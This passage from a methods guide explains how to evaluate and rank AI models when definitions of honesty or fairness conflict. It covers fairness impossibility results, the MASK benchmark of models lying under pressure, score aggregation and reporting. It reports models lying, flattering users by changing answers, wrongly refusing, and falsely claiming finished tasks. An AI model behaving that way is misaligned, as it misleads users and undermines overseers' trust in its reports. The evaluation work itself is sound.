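Three of the four kinds of training produced models that were both more prudent and less over-conservative than the prompted model, so greater prudence does not always require more over-conservativeness. Among the trained models, though, the more prudent ones were also more over-conservative. The improvement was also less clear on a second set of questions, where all the trained models were more prudent than the prompted one but withheld more correct answers.

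The researchers used correct answers as a stand-in for knowledge, so a model that sincerely believes something false counts as not knowing the answer. Their scores therefore fit a definition of honesty based on truth or ignorance better than one based on belief. Llama 2 is several generations old, and its rates are weak evidence about current models. The two scores are still useful because an evaluator can calculate them for any model that can decline a question.

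Choosing a threshold still requires a judgement about which error is worse. In the invented example, both thresholds produce 20 errors in total. A hospital worried about false medical advice would probably choose the higher threshold, while someone using a model to brainstorm quiz answers might prefer the lower one.

### Three kinds of conflict

The examples so far involve two kinds of conflict, one mathematical and one caused by an imperfect model. A third kind is moral. When the tired user wants a model to decide whether they should quit their job, following their wish conflicts with protecting their capacity to decide. A more capable model would give better advice but would still face the same choice.

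| Kind of conflict | Evidence for it | What a better model would change |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical | A derivation that connects the scores of every imperfect model | It can narrow the gap but cannot close it while errors remain |
| Imperfect model | Another model, or a person with the same information, does better under both definitions | It can reduce or remove the conflict |
| Moral | One definition requires what the other forbids in the same reply, and informed people defend both | Very little |

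An evaluator can test which kind is present by taking a sample of cases in which models satisfied one definition and failed the other, and asking people to write replies that satisfy both. The writers should see only what the model saw. Writers who knew a user's real intentions, for example, could sort harmful requests from harmless ones in a way that no model could.

If the writers find a reply that satisfies both definitions, the conflict in those cases came from the model. If they fail because the definitions require opposite things, the conflict is probably moral, though someone may still find a reply they missed. For example, a model could tell the tired user which way it leans, explain why and ask what matters most to them. Whether that reply satisfies both definitions depends on how strictly each is written.

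Mathematical conflicts require a different check because they concern rates over many cases. A single refusal cannot show that the wrongful refusal rates for security and medicines must differ. The evaluator has to write each definition as a formula and check whether the formulas can all hold at once, given the base rates. Finding that no evaluated model did well on every definition does not prove a conflict, because another model might.

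*How do Large Language Models Navigate Conflicts between Honesty and Helpfulness?* (Liu, Sumers and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of an apparent conflict that came from the models. Honesty and helpfulness are separate values, but the same reasoning applies to two definitions of one value. Language models acted as guides to tourists who were choosing mushrooms. Each feature, such as spots or a red colour, had a point value, and the model could make one of 30 statements about these point values. If spots were worth one point, "Spots are +1" was true and useful, while "Spots are +2" was false but could lead the tourist to the same good choice.

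When the researchers prompted smaller models to reason before answering, the models became more helpful but often less honest. GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo were always truthful and generally helpful, so the task did not force a choice between the two. The researchers designed a later experiment to make the models choose between an honest statement and a helpful one. That experiment shows which value a model puts first, but not how often the values conflict in ordinary conversation. Evaluators should check whether a multiple-choice test has created a conflict by leaving out a reply that would satisfy both definitions.

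A conflict can also be partly mathematical and partly moral. The formula for refusals shows that some inequality between topics is unavoidable, but which of precision, missed harm or wrongful refusal should be unequal is a moral question.

### Are all the criteria requirements of fairness?

One response to the theorems is that a fair tool never had to satisfy all these criteria. The philosopher Brian Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, argues for this with an imaginary example. Each person receives a coin labelled with its chance of landing heads, then goes at random to room A or room B. We predict heads if the label is above 0.5 and tails if it is below. Nobody could make better predictions from the labels, and we ignore which room a person is in, so the method seems perfectly fair. The results can still differ between rooms:

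| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 labelled 0.75 and 8 labelled 0.125 | 10 labelled 0.6 and 10 labelled 0.4 |
| People whose coin lands heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 60% |

The figures assume that the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels predict. The method makes more mistakes in room B because the coins there are closer to 50:50. It violates ten of the 11 criteria Hedden examines from the literature, all except calibration within groups, even though the rooms have equal base rates. Hedden also argues for keeping calibration because without it the same score would be evidence of different things in different groups.

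The same thing could happen with refusals. Suppose requests about medicines are usually clearly harmful or clearly harmless, while requests about security are often ambiguous. A model could apply one rule to both topics, refusing whenever harm is more likely than not, and still make more mistakes about security. A gap in wrongful refusals between the topics would be a reason to look at borderline requests on each, but would not by itself prove bias.

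Critics object that people differ from coins because race and gender influence the features that a tool uses, whereas the room has no effect on the coin. In *People are not coins*, Hertweck (2023) summarizes a reply to Hedden, written with three colleagues, which holds that morally distinct types of predictions need different fairness constraints. Hedden accepts that the example is unrealistic, but points out that one fair method that violates a criterion is enough to show that fairness does not require that criterion. Hedden also allows that a violation can be evidence of unfairness.

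The example seems to show that unequal error rates do not always mean unfairness. It does not establish how often they indicate unfairness in courts, where each group's history affects both the data and the outcomes.

An evaluator can test each definition of honesty in a similar way, by imagining a clearly honest model and checking whether it violates the definition. A model that sincerely repeats an error from an outdated textbook would violate a definition based on truth. Someone who still considers that model honest has a reason to treat accuracy as evidence of honesty rather than a requirement for it. The test can show why someone rejects a definition, but it is less persuasive here than with the coins, because people who define honesty as truth may not agree that the model is honest.

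The evaluator needs a reason beyond the conflict itself to drop a definition, because the theorems show only that some criteria cannot be satisfied at the same time, not which ones are mistaken.

### Approximate satisfaction

Another response keeps the criteria but requires only approximate equality. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, point out that people who use these tools often tolerate a gap of a few percentage points. They found that the gaps between groups in FPR, FNR and PPV could often all be kept within 5 points when base rates differed by up to 10 points, and sometimes when they differed by up to 20.

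Here is an invented example with base rates of 50% and 40%:

| | Base rate | PPV | FNR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 50% | 80% | 20% | 20.0% |
| Group 2 | 40% | 78% | 18% | 15.4% |

Every gap is below 5 points, although exact equality is impossible. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version of the theorem, in which a tool can come very close to meeting all their conditions only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. The gaps here are consistent with that result because a 5-point margin allows moderate differences in base rates.

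Bell and colleagues also examined real data on exams, loans, diabetes, employment and other outcomes. For each of 32 combinations of an outcome and a characteristic such as sex or race, they searched for a group of people that a tool could select while keeping all three measures within a small margin. They found such a group for 29 of the 32 combinations.

Whether a suitable selection existed depended on how close the base rates were to 50%, as well as on the difference between them. For a German exam in Ukraine, the base rates of rural and urban students differed by 18.4 points, and no suitable selection existed. For long travel times to work in the United States, the base rates of racial groups differed by 20.6 points, but suitable selections existed when the tool could select between 5% and 55% of people. The travel-time rates were much closer to 50%, where there is more room to satisfy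 all three criteria.

These results show that a suitable selection exists, but not that a model can find it. The search used each person's actual outcome, which a real tool would have to predict. Bell and colleagues say that finding such models remains an open problem. Their work is a reason for evaluators to check whether a conflict matters in practice, but not to assume that a developer can remove it.

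Whether the definitions are approximately satisfied also depends on how the evaluator measures the gap. In the refusal example, wrongful refusal was 20% for security and 5% for medicines, a difference of 15 points. A better model with 95% precision and 5% missed harm on both topics would have wrongful refusal rates of 5% and 1.25%. The difference would fall to 3.75 points, within a 5-point margin, but people asking about security would still be four times as likely to be wrongly refused. As long as precision and missed harm are equal across topics, this ratio depends only on the base rates, so improving the model does not change it.

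Some rules use ratios. Under the four-fifths rule in American employment law, a protected group's selection rate is evidence of adverse impact if it is less than four-fifths of the rate for the group with the highest rate. An evaluator who applied a similar rule to wrongful refusals would fail the better model, but would pass it under a rule that allowed a 5-point difference.

Approximation can also help with ideals that can't be fully achieved for other reasons. *Embracing Contradiction* discusses political neutrality, which can mean following neutral procedures, having neutral aims or having neutral effects. The philosopher John Rawls considered neutral effects impossible, since any institution makes some ways of life easier than others. The philosopher Joseph Raz considered comprehensive neutrality unattainable in practice, but argued that neutrality can be a matter of degree.

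*Embracing Contradiction* describes work by Fisher and colleagues, who tested several partial forms of neutrality on nine language models with 7,314 political queries. Refusing to answer scored 100% for safety but did poorly on usefulness. Presenting a range of reasonable views scored well on fairness but risked giving users too much information. An evaluator can measure how closely a model approaches each form of neutrality, even if none of the models could achieve them all.

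*Embracing Contradiction* recommends that researchers set a range of acceptable inconsistency instead of trying to eliminate it. Bell and colleagues add that researchers should choose this margin in advance and consult the people affected and experts in the subject. For the refusal test, the evaluator would ask people working in computer security and medicine how much wrongful refusal they could accept. The register should then state the margin, whether it is a difference or a ratio, and the base rates the evaluator expects in actual use.

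## Comparing models when the rankings differ

When definitions rank models differently, the evaluator has to choose how to compare the models, and that choice can decide which one comes first. MASK, a benchmark that tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, is a good worked example because full results for 32 models are public. The models date from early 2025 or before, so the results are useful for comparing methods but are a poor guide to current models.

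### How MASK tests honesty

In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) built about 1,500 examples, each around a factual proposition, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. The test has three steps:

1. A pressure prompt puts the model in a situation that gives it a reason to lie, such as drafting a press statement.
2. In separate conversations, neutral prompts ask the model about the proposition three times. For yes-or-no propositions, there are two more questions on related details. If the answers conflict, the model counts as having no belief.
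3. A judge model works out which position each reply takes, and a program compares the statement made under pressure with the belief.

MASK scores a statement as honest if it matches the model's belief and as a lie if it contradicts that belief. In all other cases, the model either avoided a clear statement, for example by replying "some people say", or had no consistent belief. About 27% of the examples give the model the facts in the prompt, so MASK assumes the model believes them and skips the second step.

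The researchers labelled 150 examples by hand, and the automatic labels matched theirs in 86.4% of cases. They also asked GPT-4o, outside its assigned role, whether it had just lied. Its answers matched MASK's labels in 83.6% of the cases that MASK had classed as honest or as lies. These results reasonably support the labels, but doubts remain about treating a neutral answer as a belief.

The choice of prompts may have disadvantaged some models. According to Scale Labs' *MASK*, the benchmark's leaderboard page, contributors wrote the prompts to trip up seven models. Four of these are among the 32: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o mini and two versions of Llama 3.1.

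### Three scores from the same labels

Let *H* be the share of examples in which a model is honest, *L* the share in which it lies, and *N* the share in which it does neither. These add up to 100%, and they give at least three honesty scores:

- Not lying: 1 − *L*, which Ren and colleagues use as their main honesty score.
- Honest: *H*.
- Honest when definite: *H* ÷ (*H* + *L*), which ignores every case in *N*.

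The table shows the scores for five of the models, with their ranks among all 32 in brackets.

| Model | Not lying | Honest | Honest when definite | Neither (*N*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 86.9% (1st) | 13.9% (32nd) | 51.5% (4th) | 73.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 78.5% (3rd) | 27.5% (9th) | 56.1% (2nd) | 51.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 75.3% (6th) | 28.7% (joint 4th) | 53.7% (3rd) | 46.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.4% (8th) | 47.6% (1st) | 64.2% (1st) | 25.8% |
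| Grok 2 | 37.0% (32nd) | 14.2% (31st) | 18.4% (32nd) | 22.8% |

Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model from Meta, ranks first on one score, last on another and fourth on the third. The ranks differ only because the scores treat the cases in *N* differently. All three use the same replies and the same labels, so neither chance nor the judge can explain the difference.

Llama 3.2 1B probably has so many of these cases because it seldom holds a consistent belief, and MASK cannot detect a lie when the model has no belief to contradict. The published table does not separate missing beliefs from evasive replies, but Ren and colleagues found that larger models give consistent answers more often. The small model's answers to neutral prompts were also accurate in only 23.0% of cases, counting a missing belief as inaccurate. Its first place for not lying is therefore weak evidence that it resists pressure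 to lie.

Commenting on a forum post announcing *The MASK Benchmark*, a reader argued for the third score, which compares honest statements only with lies, because evasion is neither clearly honest nor clearly dishonest. One of the benchmark's developers replied that the paper's appendix has a similar score, which drops the cases without a belief but keeps the evasions. The developer said they had not used it as the main score because it drops different examples for different models, which might make comparisons unfair, but that they considered the appendix score and the main score "equally valid".

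The developer also argued that a model that always evades should have a lying rate of 0%. But MASK counts misleading omissions as evasion, as the developer acknowledged, so a model could mislead users that way and still get a perfect score for not lying. The reader's score has a different weakness, since a model that made one honest statement and evaded every other question would score 100%.

Each score measures something worth knowing. The not-lying score measures how often a model avoids stating a falsehood it does not believe. The honest share measures how often someone who pressures the model still learns what it believes. The third score measures how far a model's definite statements can be trusted.

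The conflict is probably smaller for newer models. Scale Labs reports an *N* of roughly 25% to 35% for models on its leaderboard, a difference of at most ten points. Since *H* equals the not-lying score minus *N*, a model that leads another by more than ten points on the not-lying score also leads on the other two scores.

### Does honesty fall as models grow?

The choice of score also affects general conclusions about AI. Ren and colleagues compared honesty with training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, across 27 models. Models trained with more compute tended to lie more, with a Spearman rank correlation of −0.60 between compute and the not-lying score. They also tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.87.

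The negative correlation between honesty and scale weakened when the developers dropped the cases without a belief. It also weakened under a stricter score, which counts a lie if the model lies even once in ten runs of a pressure prompt. With both changes, the correlation disappeared. In the announcement, the developers said they were not confident that honesty falls with scale, only that it does not improve.

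The reader in the comments correlated the scores with accuracy instead, and got −0.72 for not lying and −0.57 for honest when definite. The final published table gives similar figures, −0.70 and −0.54. For the honest share, which the reader did not test, it gives +0.21. That correlation could be chance, since its 95% interval runs from about −0.15 to 0.52, and it falls to 0.08 without Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These data suggest that more accurate models lie more often, but not that they are honest less often. Both can be true because more accurate models have fewer cases in *N*.

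Results for newer models are mixed. A later analysis found that not-lying scores correlated positively with three capability benchmarks, at 0.52 for ARC-AGI-1, 0.47 for LiveBench and 0.15 for Humanity's Last Exam. Each comparison used fewer than 30 models, and the 0.15 correlation could be due to chance. *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models*, which previews a test of seven newer models, reports that most still follow the old downward trend. Two are much more honest than the trend predicts and also among the most accurate. Training choices may therefore matter more than size, as Ren and colleagues also suggested.

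### Ranges and worst cases

The simplest comparison gives each model's lowest and highest scores. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranges from 47.6% to 73.4%, and Llama 3.2 1B from 13.9% to 86.9%. The third score always lies between the other two, so the width of the range equals *N*. Grok 2 has the narrowest range of the five models because it does badly on every score, so a narrow range does not mean that a model is good.

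Someone who wants to guard against the least favourable definition could compare each model's lowest score. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranks first on this measure with 47.6%, followed by Qwen2.5 3B with 30.7%. But the honest share is the lowest of the three scores for every model, so this is the same as comparing honest shares. The same problem arises whenever one definition is harder to satisfy than the rest.

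Comparing each model's worst rank avoids this, but it gives a different winner. Llama 2 13B never ranks below sixth, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranks eighth for not lying. A model's worst rank also depends on which other models are tested. If the evaluator had tested only these two and the 3B and 7B versions of Qwen2.5, Claude's worst rank would be second and Llama 2 13B's would be fourth.

### Dominance

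One model dominates another if it scores at least as well under every definition and better under at least one. This comparison doesn't require deciding how much each definition matters, and anyone who accepts the list of definitions should accept the result. Claude 3.7 Sonnet dominates 24 of the other 31 models. Only five models are not dominated by any other: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3.2 1B, Qwen2.5 0.5B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 13B. An evaluator can rule out the remaining 27.

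Small differences can distort this comparison. Thirty models dominate Grok 2, but Llama 3.2 1B does not, because its honest share is 0.3 points lower than Grok 2's. That is about five examples out of 1,500, far too few to matter. If we treat the results for two models as independent, a gap of less than about three points in their not-lying scores could easily be due to chance. Llama 2 13B's 1.9-point lead over Claude 3.7 Sonnet is therefore uncertain too. Evaluators should set a margin in advance and treat smaller gaps as ties.

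Scale Labs similarly ranks each model at one plus the number of models whose confidence intervals lie entirely above its own. Claude 3.7 Sonnet shares 27th place with three other models, whose scores range from 70.47% to 72.93%. This method prevents tiny gaps from deciding a rank, but two intervals can overlap slightly even when the difference between the models is statistically significant.

Ruling out dominated models often doesn't identify a single best model, and here it leaves five. A minimum standard for capability may help. Among the 13 models with at least 70% accuracy, Claude 3.7 Sonnet leads on all three scores. The evaluator must base the standard on what the intended use requires, and should register it before testing.

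xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports results on two sycophancy measures that illustrate dominance among more recent models. The first is how often a model changes its answer when the user suggests a wrong one. The second is how often its replies differ substantially between users who state opposite beliefs. Lower scores are better on both.

| Model | Changes its answer | Differs between users |
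|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 7% | 36% |
| Grok 4.20, single agent | 4% | 35% |
| Grok 4.20, several agents | 3% | 38% |

The single-agent version of Grok 4.20 narrowly dominates Grok 4. The multi-agent version does not, because it does better than Grok 4 on the first measure but slightly worse on the second. Neither version of Grok 4.20 dominates the other.

### Weighted averages

Averaging is probably popular largely because it always produces a ranking. In *Vote'n'Rank*, Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues (2022) describe ranking by the mean as the "unspoken utilitarian" principle of AI benchmarks. With equal weights, Claude 3.7 Sonnet averages 61.7% across the three MASK scores and Llama 3.2 1B averages 50.8%. But choosing equal weights is also a judgement about what matters, and an overall score may be unreliable, as the very wide interval for average safety in *Safety Under Scaffolding* showed.

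Weights are easier to choose when they have a plain meaning. Suppose the not-lying score has weight *w* and the honest share has weight 1 − *w*. Since 1 − *L* = *H* + *N*,

*w* × (1 − *L*) + (1 − *w*) × *H* = *H* + *w* × *N*.

So *w* is the credit a model gets for a case in *N*, on a scale where an honest statement earns 1 and a lie earns 0. Llama 3.2 1B overtakes Claude 3.7 Sonnet when

13.9 + 73.0*w* > 47.6 + 25.8*w*,

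which means *w* must be above 0.71. Someone has to believe that saying nothing definite is at least 71% as good as being honest before preferring the small model. Few people would say this about a model that has no belief, though some might about one that politely declines to answer. A better formula would give the two kinds of case separate credits, but this requires publishing their shares separately.

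An evaluator who cannot justify one set of weights can work out how many sets favour each model. With three scores, every possible set of weights is a point in a triangle, and those that favour Llama 3.2 1B fill one corner. The small model leads Claude by 13.5 points for not lying and trails by 33.7 and 12.7 points on the other two, so the corner's share of the triangle is

13.5/(13.5 + 33.7) × 13.5/(13.5 + 12.7) = 0.15.

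Claude 3.7 Sonnet comes first under the other 85% of weightings. The remaining three undominated models never come first, because at least one of Claude and Llama 3.2 1B beats them whatever the weights.

This figure, like the share of specifications a model wins, depends on what the evaluator includes. Without the third score, Llama 3.2 1B would win under 29% of weightings instead of 15%. The calculation also treats all weightings as equally reasonable, including one that gives two of the scores no weight.

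### Definitions as voters

Another approach is to use only the order in which each definition ranks the models, as if the definitions were voters and the models were candidates. This avoids comparing percentages that mean different things. However, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that every such method has a serious flaw. Applied to models, his theorem concerns five conditions:

- The method works for any combination of rankings.
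- It produces one consistent order, with ties allowed.
- If every definition ranks model A above model B, the overall order does too.
- The overall order of A and B depends only on how the definitions order A and B, whatever other models are in the comparison.
- No single definition always gets its way.

With at least three models and two definitions, no method that uses only rankings can meet all five.

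Majority voting can fail to produce a consistent order. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, give a real example from a benchmark's questions on formal logic, which ranks models by accuracy, speed and the length of their output:

| Measure | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 |
| Speed | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| Short output | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 |

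GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on two of the three measures, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on two. These majority comparisons form a cycle, so none of the three models can come first. The researchers searched sets of three accuracy and efficiency measures and found cycles like this in 51 of the benchmark's 57 subjects.

Average rank always gives a consistent order, but it breaks the fourth condition, as the MASK results show. Each cell below gives the model's ranks for not lying, honest, and honest when definite, then their average.

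| Models compared | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| These two only | 2, 1, 1: average 1.33 | 1, 2, 2: average 1.67 |
| These two, Llama 3.1 8B and QwQ 32B | 4, 1, 1: average 2.00 | 1, 2, 2: average 1.67 |

Claude wins the first comparison and loses the second, although its scores are the same in both. The two extra models are worse than Llama 2 7B on every score but better than Claude on not lying. A developer could exploit this by submitting extra models that push a rival down the ranking. Gordienko and colleagues found that adding one model could reverse the order of two others in 44 of the 57 subjects.

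An evaluator can still compare models despite Arrow's theorem by giving up one of its conditions or using more information than rankings. Dominance gives up a complete order, so it leaves some pairs of models undecided. Choosing a single definition gives up the last condition. This choice is usually called "dictatorship", but it is sensible when only one definition matters for the decision.

The first condition is also stronger than many evaluations need, because some combinations of rankings never occur. For example, majority voting over the three MASK scores cannot produce a circle. If one model has a higher honest share than another and also lies less, it must have a higher ratio of honest statements to lies, so it also ranks higher on the third score, honest when definite. If the first two scores disagree, the third determines the majority. Majority voting therefore always follows the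 third score, and an evaluator who uses it has in effect chosen that score.

Gordienko and colleagues looked for a more general pattern called single-peakedness. Rankings are single-peaked if we can arrange the models in a line so that each measure ranks one model highest and ranks the others lower the further they are from it on either side. For example, if the models are arranged by size, one measure might rank a large model highest and another a medium-sized one. Majority voting then gives a consistent order. Of 3,486 combinations of models and measures, 1,426 had this pattern in all 57 subjects. Evaluators can check for it before using a majority vote, but they have no reason to assume it for rival definitions of a value.

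Using the sizes of the scores also avoids the theorem, as long as they have a common unit. A point of *H* and a point of *N* each represent 15 of the 1,500 MASK examples, so *H* + *w* × *N* makes sense once someone has chosen *w*. Adding another model cannot change how this sum orders two existing ones. A point of the third score represents a different number of examples depending on the model. It is about 11 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet but only about four for Llama 3.2 1B, because the small model makes far fewer definite statements. An average that includes the third score always gives a consistent order, but it is less clear what the average measures.

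The problem is worse for scores from different tests. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) treats the tasks in a benchmark as voters and points out that a task with widely spread scores can dominate an average, and that improvement may be easier on one task than another. A five-point gain on MASK is not necessarily as valuable as a five-point gain on a test of factual accuracy, even though both are percentages.

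They tested how much this matters by replacing some of a task's correct answers with random ones. This moves the models' scores on that task closer together but should leave their order the same. The overall ranking still changed, sometimes by a lot. On one popular leaderboard, one model moved by 45% of the greatest possible distance even though every task kept at least half of its original answers.

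Benchmarks that rank models by how often they beat others had a similar weakness. Adding lower-ranked models changed the order at the top. In more than half of the 11 benchmarks tested, a leading model moved half the maximum possible distance or more. Zhang and Hardt searched for the additions that would change the rankings most, so ordinary additions would usually have smaller effects.

The more the tasks in a benchmark disagreed, the less stable its overall ranking was. The correlation between disagreement and instability was 0.77 or 0.96 for benchmarks that average scores and 0.50 or 0.61 for those that combine ranks, depending on the measure of instability. Most of the tasks measure capabilities, so applying the result to values is an analogy. But rival definitions often disagree, so any single ranking built from them is likely to be unstable.

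### Matching the method to the decision

| Decision | Suitable method | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing up a shortlist | Dominance, with a margin for ties | It removes weak models without ranking the definitions |
| Choosing a model for one known use | One definition, or an average with stated weights | The use can justify the choice |
| Advising people who define the value differently | The range, and the share of weightings each model wins | Readers can see whether their own definition changes the result |
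| Deciding whether a model is safe to release | A separate limit for each definition | A good score under one definition cannot hide a bad one under another |
| Tracking progress between versions | The same definition and scoring rule each time | A change in the score then reflects the model |

When the use is known, evaluators can choose *w* based on what happens after an evasive reply. A hospital whose patients can easily ask a nurse might set it high, because an evasive reply delays them by only a few minutes. A researcher using a model to check facts gains nothing from evasion and might set it near zero. The hospital would also need a minimum standard for accuracy, because a high *w* alone would favour Llama 3.2 1B.

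Whether a model passes a release limit depends heavily on the scoring rule, so a limit means little until the developer specifies that rule. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critical forum post, reports that xAI set a limit of 50% for dishonesty on MASK and then released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a rate of 71.9%. xAI explained that the model was for coding and that it did not expect wide use as a general assistant. A 50% limit on *L* would fail only Grok 2 and DeepSeek V3 among the 32 models in the original table. The same limit on lies as a share of definite statements would fail 26 of the 32. A 50% limit on lying at least once in ten attempts would fail 18 of the 29 models with results.

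Progress is difficult to track when the definition changes. In the Grok 4.20 card, xAI reports that dishonesty on a modified version of MASK fell from 43% for Grok 4 to 27% for Grok 4.20. xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* then reports 0.67% for Grok 4.5, but on a revised test that no longer counts obvious role-play as lying. Excluding role-play is defensible, but without scores for both models under one definition, nobody can tell how much of the fall from 27% to 0.67% came from better behaviour and how much from the new definition. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* reports revised-test rates of 0.67% for Grok 4.5 and 1.90% for Grok 4.6, so the later model did slightly worse under the same definition, even though its rate is far below Grok 4.20's.

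## Writing the report and checking someone else's

A good report lets readers compare models under the same definition and see which conclusions depend on a definition they might reject. xAI's model cards for Grok 4.20 and Grok 4.5 do not allow that comparison.

### What to include

An evaluator who writes "91% honest" leaves readers to guess what "honest" means. In *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities*, Chouldechova, Atalla and colleagues want evaluators to state the concept, the context and the metric. For a hospital's medicines assistant, the concept could be making no false statements, the context could be patients' questions about medicines they already take, and the metric could be the share of replies without a false statement.

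A report on rival definitions should contain:

- a headline of one or two sentences that mentions any conflict between the definitions
- each definition in words, with the reason for including it
- each definition the evaluator excluded or could not measure, with the reason
- a score for each definition, with the number of questions, a 95% interval, and the range across prompts and judges
- the conclusions that hold under every definition
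- the conclusions that depend on one definition, and which one
- the cause of each disagreement, with the evidence for it
- the decision rule, the date the evaluator registered it, and any later changes
- the settings another team would need to repeat the evaluation.

The interval and the range describe different kinds of uncertainty. Asking more questions narrows the interval, but it doesn't correct for a judge whose instructions are too strict.

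The settings matter because evaluators can score the same benchmark in different ways. In *SafetyRepro*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) ran one small open model through three popular evaluation packages with the same nominal settings. Its scores differed by up to 21.7 points on TruthfulQA and 22.7 points on BBQ. One package compared how likely the model was to produce each full answer, while another compared how likely it was to produce each of the letters A to D, so the packages were measuring different things. The paper includes a disclosure template, the GRID card, for recording such choices.

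### A report on an invented system

Marlow 2 is a fictional assistant that answers patients' questions about medicines. A hospital wants to know whether Marlow 2 is more honest than Marlow 1, the version it uses now. The main part of the report could read as follows.

Marlow 2 makes false statements in 9% of its replies, down from 16% for Marlow 1, but leaves out facts that patients need in 33%, up from 21%. Which version is more honest depends on whether false statements or omissions matter more.

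Definitions:

- Truth: the reply contains no false statement. Included because patients may act on errors.
- Completeness: the reply mentions every fact on a list that two pharmacists wrote for the question. Included because an omission can mislead a patient as badly as an error.
- Belief: when a patient pushes back, the model does not contradict its answers to neutral versions of the question. Included because patients often push back.
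- Framing: the reply does not mislead through emphasis. Unmeasured because no judge met the agreement threshold on trial transcripts.
- Readability: excluded because everyone consulted considered it a separate value.

Scores, from 500 questions per definition:

| Definition | Marlow 1 | Marlow 2 | Difference in points (95% interval) | Range of differences across three wordings and two judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
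| Truth | 84% | 91% | +7 (+3 to +11) | +5 to +9 |
| Completeness | 79% | 67% | −12 (−17 to −7) | −15 to −8 |
| Belief | 80% | 82% | +2 (−3 to +7) | −2 to +5 |

Holds under every definition: neither version reaches 95%, the level the hospital set for use without a pharmacist.

Depends on the definition: Marlow 2 is better under truth and worse under completeness. The test found no clear difference under belief.

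The disagreement arises because Marlow 2 writes shorter replies, averaging 70 words against the other version's 150. A short reply has fewer chances to include an error but less room for the facts on the list. When the evaluators asked both versions for about 110 words, the gaps fell to 2 points for truth and 3 points for completeness, both small enough to be chance.

The hospital will use Marlow 2, but only for patients who also speak to a pharmacist. The rule it registered before testing bases the decision for these patients on the truth score, which must be at least 85%. The pharmacist goes through the standard facts with every patient, which makes up for the model's omissions, but may never hear about a false statement that the patient believed.

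Averaging the scores across the three definitions would have hidden nearly all of this, because Marlow 1 averages 81% and Marlow 2 averages 80%. Counting wins would favour Marlow 2 by two definitions to one, although its lead under the belief definition could easily be due to chance.

Knowing the cause also helps the hospital decide what to do next. If the definitions had conflicted for moral reasons, the hospital would have had to accept the conflict. Here it can ask the developer for longer replies and test again.

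### Turning scores into a decision

The hospital's rule names one definition for a particular use, which works when the evaluator can explain why the other definitions matter less there. When several kinds of failure would each be unacceptable, the rule can instead require the model to pass under every definition, as the hospital does for patients who will not speak to a pharmacist. Before adopting such a rule, the evaluator should check that the limits do not conflict, because no model could pass if they did.

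Whoever sets the rule should set it before seeing the scores and state what counts as a pass. A model that scores 86% on 500 questions has a 95% interval of about 83% to 89%. It passes an 85% minimum if only the score has to clear it, but fails if the whole interval has to.

Limits without numbers are hard for outsiders to check. Mowshowitz (2026), reviewing Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5.2 in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed that the model had not reached the company's higher threshold for biological weapons, but wanted to know what kind of result would have triggered it. That threshold concerns what a model can do, but the same problem arises with honesty.

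Requiring a pass on every test has a cost that grows with the number of tests. A false alarm occurs when a model that truly meets every limit fails at least one test by chance. If each test wrongly fails such a model with probability *a*, and the tests' errors are independent, the false-alarm rate for *k* tests is

1 − (1 − *a*)^*k*.

With *a* = 5%, the rate rises quickly:

| Number of tests | False-alarm rate |
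|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 3 | 14% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 20 | 64% |

The real rate is usually lower when evaluators label the same replies under several definitions, because the errors tend to coincide, but it cannot fall below 5%, the rate for a single test.

The 5% is only an example, since *a* depends on how far the model's true score is above the limit. Suppose the limit is 85% and the model's true score is 87% under each of five definitions. With 500 questions per test, the model has about a 9% chance of scoring below the limit on any one test, and a 38% chance of failing at least one of the five. With 2,000 questions per test, these chances fall to about 0.4% and 2%. Demanding stronger evidence before failing a model would also reduce false alarms, but it would let more bad models pass, whereas asking more questions reduces both errors.

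The rule also needs to limit retests. A model with a true score of 83% has about a 12% chance of passing the 85% limit on 500 questions. If its developer can test it five times, with fresh questions each time, and keep the best result, the chance rises to 46%.

The specification can also decide whether a model passes. *SafetyRepro* has a formula for this. If a share *p* of *n* specifications gives a pass, then two evaluators who each pick a different specification at random will disagree with probability

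2*p*(1 − *p*) × *n* ÷ (*n* − 1).

If a model passes under 36 of 48 specifications, two evaluators who each pick a specification at random will reach opposite verdicts about 38% of the time. The pass rule should therefore say whether the model has to pass on average, under one named specification, or under all of them.

### What recent system cards report

AI companies publish their test results for a new model in a document called a system card. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards. It gives several measures of honesty and harmlessness, and their results do not all agree.

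| What Anthropic tested | Result for Claude Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|
| Honesty under pressure | Less honest than recent Claude models, mostly on false claims it judged to be low in harm |
| Factual questions without sources | Declined less often than Mythos 5, and gave more correct and more incorrect answers |
| False claims to have finished a task | Less likely than in previous models |
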